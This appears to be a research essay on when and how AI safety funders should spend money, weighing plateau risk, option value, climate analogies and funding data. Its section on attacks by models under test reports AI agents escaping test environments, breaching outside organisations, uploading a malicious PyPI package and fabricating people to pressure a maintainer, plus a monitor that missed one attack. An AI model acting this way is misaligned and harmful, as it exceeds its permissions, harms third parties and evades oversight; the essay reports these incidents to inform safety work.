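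The rates are lower partly because money left over after safe AGI still does some good in this model. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the recommended spending was much faster, in some cases the whole fund at once. Part of the disagreement about spending rates is therefore about what else the money could do rather than when AI will arrive.

Both models also assume that one funder controls all the money. In reality there are several, so each should consider what the others will do. Suppose the best plan is to spend 10% of all safety money this year, and funders with 60% of the money are spending 15% of theirs. That is already 9% of all safety money. A funder with the remaining 40% should then spend only 2.5% of its own money, even if it agrees that 10% is the right total.

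But if the other funders expect someone else to pay for urgent work, they may save more of their own money, and AI companies may cut their safety budgets. This makes the problem a game between funders, which quickly becomes too complicated to solve. The single-funder model is a reasonable approximation when one donor dominates or the main donors coordinate, but a small donor could make a serious mistake by copying its percentages.

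### What a possible plateau changes

These models assume that powerful AI arrives eventually. Suppose instead that there is a fixed chance q that it never does, for instance because of a lasting plateau below the catastrophe level. If p(t) still describes the arrival dates in case it does come, the objective becomes

(1 − q)·∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−d·t) dt

If powerful AI never arrives, no schedule does any good, so that case adds nothing to the integral. The factor 1 − q lowers every schedule's score in the same proportion. The best schedule is therefore the same whether q is 5% or 50%, as long as unspent money has no other use. Cook and Corlouer make a similar point about worlds in which AGI goes well or badly whatever funders do.

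This stays true as time passes. Each year without powerful AI makes it more likely that powerful AI will never come, but that only changes the factor in front of the integral. The funder should plan as if powerful AI will arrive, because the plan makes no difference if it doesn't.

The result changes when money has other uses. Suppose each dollar does an amount of good v in another cause, whether or not powerful AI arrives, and B(x) is the benefit of spending x on safety if it does arrive. The funder should then increase x until

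(1 − q)·B′(x) = v

where B′(x) is the benefit of the next dollar. As an illustration, let B grow as x^0.3, like research in Cook and Corlouer's model. The best budget is then proportional to (1 − q)^(1/0.7). A 5% chance that powerful AI never arrives lowers the budget by 7%, a 20% chance lowers it by 27%, and a 50% chance by 63%. Since a lasting plateau below the catastrophe level probably has a chance of less than 5%, it is only a small reason to spend less on safety.

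This condition also limits a common argument for early spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that decision-makers should plan for AGI to arrive soon, because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. It warns that this reasoning can justify almost any level of spending. A funder can decide when to stop by comparing the value of the next dollar spent on safety with the value of its best other use, although both values are very hard to estimate.

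A temporary stall is different because it delays powerful AI. Take an invented fund that spends a share y now and the rest in five years, by which time the savings have grown by 50%. Powerful AI arrives within those five years with probability a, which is too soon for the second round of spending to help. If the chance of success rises in proportion to research, and research again follows the power 0.3, the funder should maximise

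y^0.3 + (1 − a)·(1.5·(1 − y))^0.3

Money spent now helps whenever powerful AI arrives, but money spent later helps only if the AI arrives late. Multiplying the whole expression by 1 − q would again leave the best y unchanged. The table starts from a 70% chance of early arrival and assumes that any stall would delay arrival beyond five years.

| Chance of a stall | Chance of arrival within five years | Best share to spend now |
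|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 82% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 80% |
| 20% | 56% | 73% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% |

In this example, the 5–20% chance given earlier for a stall starting by the end of 2028 lowers the best share to spend now by 2 to 9 percentage points. Even with a 50% chance of a stall, it is best to spend most of the money in the first round. The effect could be larger on an S-shaped curve, where a funder facing a hard problem gains more from saving. The funder in the example also commits in advance, so the example doesn't cover the option of waiting for evidence of a stall.

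### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), rather than when to spend money. His answer, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The paper counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

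(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't present this as an acceptable risk, and his later versions add safety progress, discounting and risk aversion, which often favour some delay.

The recommended pause depends on when safety work is most productive. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong gives the assumed rates:

| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year |
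|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | up to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Right after it exists | about 4 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Afterwards | no limit | 2% |

Bostrom calls the burst of progress after AGI exists a "safety windfall". Researchers can test the system itself instead of weaker ones, and perhaps use it to speed up their work. At these rates, work in the first 16 months after AGI exists reduces the risk by 48%, as much as almost 13 years of earlier work at 5% a year.

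Suppose AGI would normally be five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work before AGI lowers that risk by 5% a year. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best policy in the model is to pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If development can go faster, the best policy is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for about 16 months, which would still launch superintelligence 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

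The windfall is only an assumption. Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy very little research just before AGI, because perhaps only a few people inside the leading company would have the access they needed. Both assumptions could be right, since those few people might learn quickly even if extra grants added almost nothing. In that case, the windfall would be a reason to train researchers and arrange their access beforehand, rather than to keep a large reserve for the final months.

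The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examined whether later safety research can be worth waiting for. The model covers the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It takes from the AI Futures Project a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. For a short pause, the hazard that each month of safety research removes is

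m·A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model. Early in the period, most of the hazard is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe. Later, less hazard remains to prevent, and the model is more dangerous to keep running.

In this model, a 12-month pause at the start that moves computing power into safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting at once remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting is clearly better only if early knowledge also loses half its value over the period. In that case, the best time to start is month nine, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

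Gan's result is evidence against waiting for a moderate rise in productivity, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because in Gan's units Bostrom's windfall makes safety research 11 to 23 times as productive, not three times. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), also favours early safety research when the computing power comes from customers, unless the research becomes more productive quickly. Both papers rely on judgments about risk and cover only the last stage of development, so they offer little guidance on grants made several years earlier.

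Most of Bostrom's critics attack the moral assumptions instead. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Responding to similar criticism in the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that he doesn't consider the paper's moral view complete, but that it could be part of a more plausible one.

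A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how the optimal wait changes if people care about future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, it becomes 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. A delay that long would leave time for the slow, serial research that a rush to AGI would cut short.

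## Should funders wait to see whether progress stalls?

A funder could keep its money until it sees whether AI progress stalls, then decide how to spend it. If AI stalled for good at a fairly harmless level, the funder could spend the money on other causes. If AI kept improving, the funder could pay for research on the systems companies had built by then, and AI might do much of that research at a lower price.

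Waiting would still lose the funder time, which matters most for work that has to be done in sequence. Clear evidence of a stall would take about a year to arrive. If progress had not stalled, time horizons that double every four months would have grown eightfold by then.

### Option value

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions that nobody can reverse, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A government can build on a piece of wild land now or leave it wild and decide again later, when it will know what the land is worth in each state. If D is the later value of the developed land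 and W that of the wild land, then

option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the value of choosing after the facts are in, and the second is the value of choosing today on the averages. The first can never be smaller.

Suppose the developed land will be worth 100, and the wild land either 200 or 20 with equal probability. Keeping the land wild is worth 110 on average. A government that waits to learn the wild land's value can keep it wild if it's worth 200 and build if it's worth 20, which gives 150 on average, so the option to wait is worth 40. Building now is better only if it earns at least 50 extra in the meantime. A government that ignored the option would build now for only 10 extra.

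Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the equivalent rule for companies: invest only when deferring costs more than the information is worth. A funder applying this rule to grants has to weigh its inability to recover spent money, which favors waiting, against the time it would lose. If it skips three years of training researchers, no later budget will restore those years.

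*Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) examines the same conflict for greenhouse gases. Warming is irreversible, which favours acting early, but investment in clean technology is also irreversible, which favours waiting, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine when to act. Acting early is better if the option value of avoiding warming, plus the cost of catching up after doing too little, exceeds the option value of not investing, plus the cost of doing too much.

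In AI, the irreversible step may be scaling up the technology rather than funding safety research. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. The society can't scale the technology back down, so restraint now preserves the option of halting later. This is a reason to slow AI development but not to delay safety research, which is one of the things that restraint allows time for in an extension of the model.

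For waiting to have option value, the funder must also be able to learn something in the meantime. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists this as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Some information comes only from doing the work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, a company that runs a small pilot learns about its own needs and keeps the larger decision open, while a company that waits builds no capability. Applying this to safety funding goes beyond the paper, but small early grants could similarly show which research works before a funder commits most of its money. The funder must be willing to stop, however, and programmes can be hard to close once people's jobs depend on them.

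### Acting before or after learning about the climate

Climate policy is the closest well-studied precedent, because governments have long debated whether to cut emissions now or wait for better science. Webster's *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (2000) compares two cases in which a government limits emissions now and sets a new limit ten years later. The cases differ in whether the government learns how severe the damage will be before it sets the second limit.

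Webster proved that learning can change today's best limit only if today's emissions alter the cost or benefit of an extra unit of emissions later. If x₁ and x₂ are emissions in the two periods and C₂ is the later cost, learning makes no difference today when

∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

It isn't enough for today's emissions to raise the total cost later. They have to affect the later decision.

In a detailed MIT model of the climate and the economy, that link was weak. There was an 80% chance that the government would learn the damage was mild and allow more emissions, and a 14% chance that it would learn the opposite and allow less. Yet the best limit today was almost always the same as it would be if the government learned nothing. Webster then strengthened the link by assuming that early limits make later cuts cheaper. With this change, the prospect of learning favoured stricter limits today when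 expected damage was moderate, and looser ones when it was high. Webster concluded that people who argue about waiting mostly disagree about the expected costs and damages, not about how much they will learn.

Safety funders' current spending probably has a strong effect on how productive their later spending will be. Suppose a funder will find out whether AI has plateaued, and will then spend either nothing or a great deal. If powerful AI is still coming, researchers trained now will make that later spending more productive, so the prospect of finding out is a reason to train more of them. But it is a reason to postpone work that the funder could do just as well later.

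More recent climate research mostly favours acting before the uncertainty is gone. *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* (Gasser, Rezai and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of plan, using 600 equally likely versions of how the Earth responds to emissions. The first kind is the best plan for each version if governments knew it was true. The second is a single plan to cover all 600, with no further learning. The single plan typically reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions a decade earlier.

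The extra early effort was larger when the damage was less reversible and when scientists understood it less. Limiting the speed of sea-level rise needed little extra effort despite great uncertainty, because the speed can fall again. Gasser and colleagues add that learning would have to be very fast to change near-term choices much. Six reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had hardly narrowed estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

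Delay can also be expensive. *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* (Daniel, Litterman and colleagues) estimates that delaying the best carbon price by ten years costs society about 4% of consumption for each year of delay. About half of the best early effort avoids roughly two thirds of the loss from doing nothing. If returns to safety work diminish in a similar way, a safety funder who doubts the case for a large early budget might still gain a lot from a moderate one.

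Economists still disagree about whether carbon prices should rise or fall as uncertainty shrinks. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner claimed that prices should decline over time. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen reject this in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, arguing that gradual learning only slows the rise.

The analogy between climate and AI has limits. Waiting is more attractive for AI because delaying safety funding does no harm if powerful AI never comes, whereas emissions cause damage in every future. People may also learn faster about AI than about the climate. They would quickly see that progress had stopped, but would take much longer to learn whether it had stopped for good. However, governments that act late on the climate can still limit further warming at greater expense, while a loss of control over AI may be irreversible.

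### A threshold for acting now

A simple model, which is illustrative and comes from no published source, shows how the chance of a plateau combines with the value lost by delaying. AI reaches a lasting plateau below the catastrophe level with probability p. Early safety work costs c. It is worth nothing if AI reaches that plateau, and B if AI does not plateau. A funder who waits learns whether AI has plateaued. If it has not, the funder then pays the same c for work that is worth only r·B because it started late.

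Waiting saves c with probability p, and loses (1 − r)·B with probability 1 − p. As long as late work would still be worth its cost, acting now is better if

B/c > p/((1 − p)(1 − r))

Early work must also be worth its cost on average, which requires B/c to exceed 1/(1 − p). The table gives whichever threshold is higher.

| Chance of a lasting plateau | Late work is worthless (r = 0) | Late work keeps half its value (r = 0.5) | Late work keeps 90% (r = 0.9) |
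|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 40 |

If a plateau has an 80% chance and late work would be nearly as good, early work has to be worth 40 times its cost to justify not waiting. Someone who believes this is right to wait in most cases. But if the chance of a plateau is smaller than the share of its value that work would lose by being done late, that chance never justifies delaying work that is worth funding at all. The chance of a lasting plateau below the catastrophe level is probably under 5%, so waiting for one makes sense only if late work would keep more than 95% of its value.

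Nobody knows the value of r. Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has even measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. r is close to 0 for a serial programme that can't finish in time, and close to 1 for a test that a contractor could run in a month. It could even be above 1 if early researchers would study the wrong systems, in which case waiting is better whatever the other numbers are.

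The prospect of cheaper research is a better reason to wait than the prospect of a plateau. Suppose late work costs only k·c. The threshold becomes

B/c > (1 − (1 − p)·k)/((1 − p)(1 − r))

With a 5% chance of a plateau and late work keeping 90% of its value (r = 0.9), halving the price raises the threshold from 1.05 to 5.5, and cutting it to a tenth raises the threshold to 9.5. If late work keeps only half its value, the same price cuts raise the threshold to just 1.1 and 1.9. The model also assumes the funder must choose between early and late work, but a real funder could train researchers now and buy cheap AI research later, when those researchers could check it.

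### Temporary stalls and the base rate

So far, the only outcomes considered have been that AI reaches a lasting plateau or keeps improving. Suppose instead that a funder sees an 80% chance of a stall, made up of a 50% chance of a lasting stall and a 30% chance of a temporary one. If the stall is temporary, a funder who waits will keep its money when progress stops and start work only when growth resumes, losing the time both before and during the stall. Temporary stalls therefore count as cases in which AI does not plateau, so p is 50%. With r = 0.5, the threshold falls from 8 to 2.

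The example assumes that five in eight stalls last, but the rough range for other technologies is lower. Of their plateaus that lasted three years, perhaps 10% to 50% reached ten. At those rates, an 80% chance of a stall would give a p of 8% to 40% and a threshold between 1.1 and 1.7. Even someone who is almost sure that AI will stall may therefore have little reason to wait.

The funder could instead start work during the stall. That would recover some of the lost time, but the funder would also pay for the work if the stall lasted, so waiting would save nothing. To save the money, the funder has to know which stalls will last. Under the Lindy rule, a stall that is t years old reaches ten years with probability t/10. A funder who wanted to be 80% sure that a stall would reach ten years would have to wait until it was eight years old.

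However, progress often resumes because a new method replaces the old one, and safety work done before the stall may not fit the new method. If that work keeps only half its value after a temporary stall, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 5. Research that applies to many kinds of AI loses less of its value.

### What happens to compute during a stall

The value of a temporary stall depends partly on whether computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreed pause in which two countries freeze their AI capability but compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement. Because more chips make the same research faster, that time would fall to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years, even though the gap in capability has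 not changed.

In the model, the speed of research grows with the square root of compute. Compute quadruples in a year, so research that resumes after a one-year pause runs twice as fast. The second column of the table shows Gan's figures for how long a secret programme would need to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The other two columns apply the same formula to illustrative cases in which compute grows more slowly during the pause and then returns to its usual rate.

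| Length of the pause | Compute grows as usual | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| One year | 11.2 months | 14.4 months | 18 months |
| Two years | 6.5 months | 11.2 months | 18 months |

If compute grows as usual, a two-year pause at the start delays the final milestone by only about a year, because the remaining progress then takes 6.5 months instead of 18. This is a numerical example of Leicht's warning that hardware improves while progress is stalled. Funders who expect to do their work after a stall would have less time for it than before.

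Applying these figures to a stall extends the model beyond an agreed pause. Developers in an agreed pause know how to continue, but in a stall they have run into a problem, and nobody knows whether more compute will help once they solve it. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing and notes that a pause could change the incentive to invest. A stall caused by a missing idea might leave chip orders intact for a year or two, which would resemble the second column. A collapse in funding or a shortage of power would look more like the last column. An agreed pause also lets developers move people and chips to safety research, whereas during a stall they would probably use them to get capability growing again.

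Extra compute could go to safety too. In Gan's model of pauses, a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, which frees the rest for safety research. Companies probably wouldn't do that without a rule or an agreement, since the same compute would let them move faster than their rivals.

### Objections to early spending

Early safety work may be aimed at the wrong systems. Someone who studied the safety of expert systems in 1985 would have learned little about the neural networks that replaced them. Gan also sees an advantage in later research, since its results have less time to go out of date, but points out that waiting leaves people unprotected from earlier dangers. This objection to early work is weaker now that AI systems help to build their successors, but it still applies to work that depends on details of current models,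 especially if a stall ends with a change of method.

If funders and researchers warn of danger and AI then stalls, they could lose credibility, and people may ignore them when progress resumes. In the threshold model with r = 0.5, a loss of credibility worth as much as the grant doubles the threshold from 8 to 16 if the chance of a plateau is 80%, but raises it only from 1.05 to 1.11 if the chance is 5%. The loss probably depends more on what people claim than on what they fund. Funders can make research grants without making public predictions, and a funder who puts the chance of powerful AI within five years at 40% isn't proved wrong if it doesn't arrive.

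*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that for risks that spread quickly, the downsides of delay often multiply, while those of acting early tend only to add up. This supports preparing early for risks such as AI systems that copy themselves between computers. It is less relevant to harms that grow slowly enough for people to correct them along the way.

The money might do more good elsewhere, such as in pandemic preparedness. In a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, published in April 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that the world was badly prepared for pandemics even without AI, and that governments should spend heavily on the problem. If AI made it easier to create a dangerous virus, he would rather control the materials needed to make one than pause AI development. Pandemic preparedness is a serious alternative because it is useful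 whether or not AI plateaus. In the threshold model, having such an alternative raises the cost c of safety work but doesn't by itself favour waiting.

Safety research can also speed up capability. If a safety method also improves the product, companies may deploy models sooner and earn more money to build stronger ones. If those models then seem safe but aren't, the research could do net harm. B would then be negative, and delaying the work would not make it positive. The objection is therefore more about which research to fund than when to fund it. It is weakest for work such as independent testing, which does little to help developers build stronger models.

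Narayanan objects more broadly to planning around sudden leaps. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), he argues that AI must learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences, so its effects will spread gradually and give people time to respond. If policymakers drop the assumption of gradual change, he says, their argument has the same structure as a case for expensive preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. He wants anyone who calls for intervention to name something measurable that would show the danger growing.

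Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research. Its abilities could then grow a great deal in a few years, with little sign of this in the products outsiders see. She asked what Narayanan would think if staff at AI companies began letting AI lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. He replied that it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Both supported rules requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally.

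Some of the evidence since then favors Cotra's position. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the kind of inside information they were discussing. But faster research doesn't show that AI can run a team or a budget. The evidence for a speedup inside AI companies is stronger than the evidence that it will reach the rest of the world suddenly.

Narayanan's objection also applies more to restrictions than to grants. He warned that governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy-handed rules because of speculative risks. His example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that united companies protecting their interests and scholars who objected on principle in opposition. But he saw an "enormous" difference between measures that reduce freedom and measures such as funding more research. A funder could accept his whole argument about gradual change and still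 pay for early research and measurement, which would help show whether he is right.

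## Which safety work is worth funding in either case?

Funders who accept the case for spending early still have to choose which safety work to fund. Some of it is useful only if AI keeps improving, but some would be useful even if progress stopped tomorrow. Several incidents in 2026 showed that existing systems already have plenty of safety problems for researchers to work on.

### Attacks by models under test

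On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each case, the model was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

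In September, Anthropic assessed an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 as the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

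The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar incident in July after deliberately allowing internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

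*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications, the model often attacked even where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

The conditions were unusual because the testers had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and the task was to attack something. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had goals beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but strong evidence that they need more safety work. Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated.

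Some of the repairs took only months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published within five weeks of the first disclosure, describes better monitoring and more secure test environments. In a simulated version of the exercise, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, though they might behave differently outside a simulation.

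Outside scrutiny also turned out to be useful, though AI companies have less commercial reason to pay for it than for repairs like these. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and its staff noticed the batch only while assembling material for METR to review.

### Seven types of work in three futures

The table compares types of safety work if AI keeps improving, if it stalls and recovers, and if it stops improving for good at about today's level. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to align AI systems in general. The entries are illustrative judgments.

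| Type of work | Time to pay off | Dependence on today's architectures | Value if growth continues | Value after a temporary stall | Value left if progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes for deployed systems | months | high | high, but short-lived | low if methods change | high |
| Evaluation and incident reporting | months to 2 years | high for tests, low for reporting | high | high | high |
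| Interpretability | 2–5 years | medium | high if tools keep up | medium | medium |
| Theory | 5 years or more | low | high if finished in time | high | low |
| Training researchers | 1–6 years | low | high | high if they stay in the field | medium |
| Institutions and law | 2–10 years | low if well drafted | high | high | medium |
| Reserves for later automated research | once AI can do the research | low | high if staff are ready | high for money, lower for chips | high for money, low for chips |

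Evaluation and incident reporting are worth funding whether or not AI capability plateaus, because they are useful for existing systems and help funders find out whether a plateau is happening. Individual tests go out of date quickly, but a rule about who must report an incident, and to whom, can remain useful for several generations of AI.

The main threat to safety work on the details of current models is that AI methods could change. For example, Leicht notes that early worries about AI that single-mindedly maximises a goal fitted deep learning poorly, while deep learning brought a new problem because people can't easily see how it reaches its decisions. Leicht therefore recommends building up regulators' expertise, access and tools, which would help them with whatever comes next.

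It is less clear whether interpretability is worth funding in either case. Anthropic used it on the July incidents and found weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not always match its internal state. Better tools could provide firm evidence. But researchers might have to rebuild those tools for a new architecture, so a funder worried about such a change should favour techniques that have been tried on several kinds of network.

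Theoretical safety work has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It would keep most of its value if AI methods changed, but it is almost worthless if it comes too late or if nobody builds more powerful systems. A temporary stall in capability would help it most, because each step depends on earlier ones and the work needs more years.

A reserve is useful only if someone can spend it well at short notice. Money can go to other causes if AI plateaus, but chips lose value as better ones appear, so a funder who wants computing power for later would usually do better to arrange access to it than to buy hardware now.

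### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord's 2014 analysis favoured growing the field first. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), he argues that people should plan for the whole range of timelines rather than choose between short ones, in which powerful AI arrives soon, and long ones. His own 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

Even people known for short timelines can be very uncertain about them. The essay quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gives AI a 28% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore about two thirds of the probability.

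Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. He thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, completing a doctorate or being promoted within a government department. AI governance was hardly a field ten years ago, and several governments now seek advice from people who work in it.

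Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If F is the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, and V is the project's value if it is in time, then

expected value = (1 − F)·V

With F at 20%, the book keeps 80% of its value. A slow project is therefore better than a quick one if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after this adjustment.

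The result depends heavily on F. If F is 50%, the slow project has to be twice as good as the quick one, and if F is 65%, almost three times as good. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate of the chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 is 65%, which would leave a new book with at most 35% of its value. The formula undervalues projects that do some good before they finish. Doctoral students, for example, often publish useful work before they graduate.

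### Concentrating on early arrival

The argument for concentrating on short timelines is that funding achieves more if powerful AI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2028, few people will have worked on its dangers and most of the obvious precautions will still need funding. By 2040, many more people and governments would have had time to respond, including some who are not yet interested. Ord accepts part of this argument. He thinks the neglect of safety work today can matter more than the chance that a slow project comes too late.

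Suppose the chance of early arrival is a. A dollar aimed at early arrival does as much expected good as one aimed at late arrival if it would do (1 − a)/a times as much good when its scenario occurs. Someone who shares Ord's forecast of 20% for the next five years should therefore concentrate on early arrival only if money would do at least four times as much good there. The threshold falls to equal good at 50% and to slightly more than half as much at 65%.

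It is less clear whether money does more good if advanced AI arrives early. There would be less competition to fund good projects, but also little time for work that must be done in sequence, and a few company employees might control the decisions that matter. Each additional project will also do less good as the neglected ones get funded. Together, these are reasons to give short timelines a larger share of the budget than their probability, but not all of it.

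Plans for late arrival could be useless by 2035 if they depend on today's politicians or products. Ord points out that by then there may be different leading companies, a different balance of power in chips and much stronger public feeling about AI. He therefore advises people with long plans to rely less on the details of the present and to compromise less with whoever is currently in charge.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while others hedge across different dates. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that most of its work would also be worth doing under long timelines.

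### Current spending on safety

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants, which passed $150 million for the year by September.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers the field most broadly. Its figures are in millions of dollars, and it says they are often best guesses. The last two rows are sums of its entries.

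| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The true total for 2026 is probably lower than $1.85 billion. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Macroscopic's figure covers all its causes, including animal welfare. Longview's figure comes from a target on a page it has since removed, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Definitions also differ. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 combines two public funds, one of them for catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351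 million covers only the three categories above.

These lists sort the money by funder, so it is harder to tell how it divides between types of work. Coefficient Giving has announced large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for the technical laboratory Redwood Research. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years. So both theory and measurement are receiving large sums.

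Manifund's estimates imply that the 13 funders together have only about 140 full-time staff to distribute these sums, or around $13 million per person this year, although some funders also use part-time evaluators. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. A funder that saves its money for a crisis would have to spend it even faster, so it should pay for grantmakers now.

AI companies report much less about their own spending. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic's estimate covers one week and only the compute it uses for research and development. It excludes salaries, and other companies may count different things as safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated staff numbers instead and concluded that the people focused on AI safety "might fit on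 a single transatlantic flight". Nvidia has promised British safety research $250 million worth of compute, spread over five years.

### How automation changes the cost of safety

Nobody knows how much safety spending would be enough, and the answer will change as AI does more of the research. Some researchers call the extra effort needed to make a system safe the "safety tax". Better AI can speed up both capability research and safety research, and the tax rises if capability research speeds up more and falls if safety research does.

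As an illustration, suppose safety research has to keep pace with capability research. If AI makes capability research A times as productive and safety research B times as productive, and safety needs a share s₀ of the effort today, then the share it needs later is

s = s₀·A/(s₀·A + (1 − s₀)·B)

This calculation starts from a 6% share for safety, although there is no evidence that 6% is enough. If AI makes capability research four times as productive and safety research twice as productive, the required share rises to 11%. If those multipliers are reversed, it falls to 3%. If capability research becomes four times as productive and safety research no more productive than before, the required share is 20%.

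Capability research may be easier to automate than safety research because its success is easier to measure. A program can check whether a model solves more problems, but it can't as easily check whether a safety idea is sound. AI models designed evaluations for METR's November test, and METR's staff found the evaluations useless, which is consistent with safety research being harder to automate. Funders can pay for better ways to judge safety research, so that AI can do more of it.

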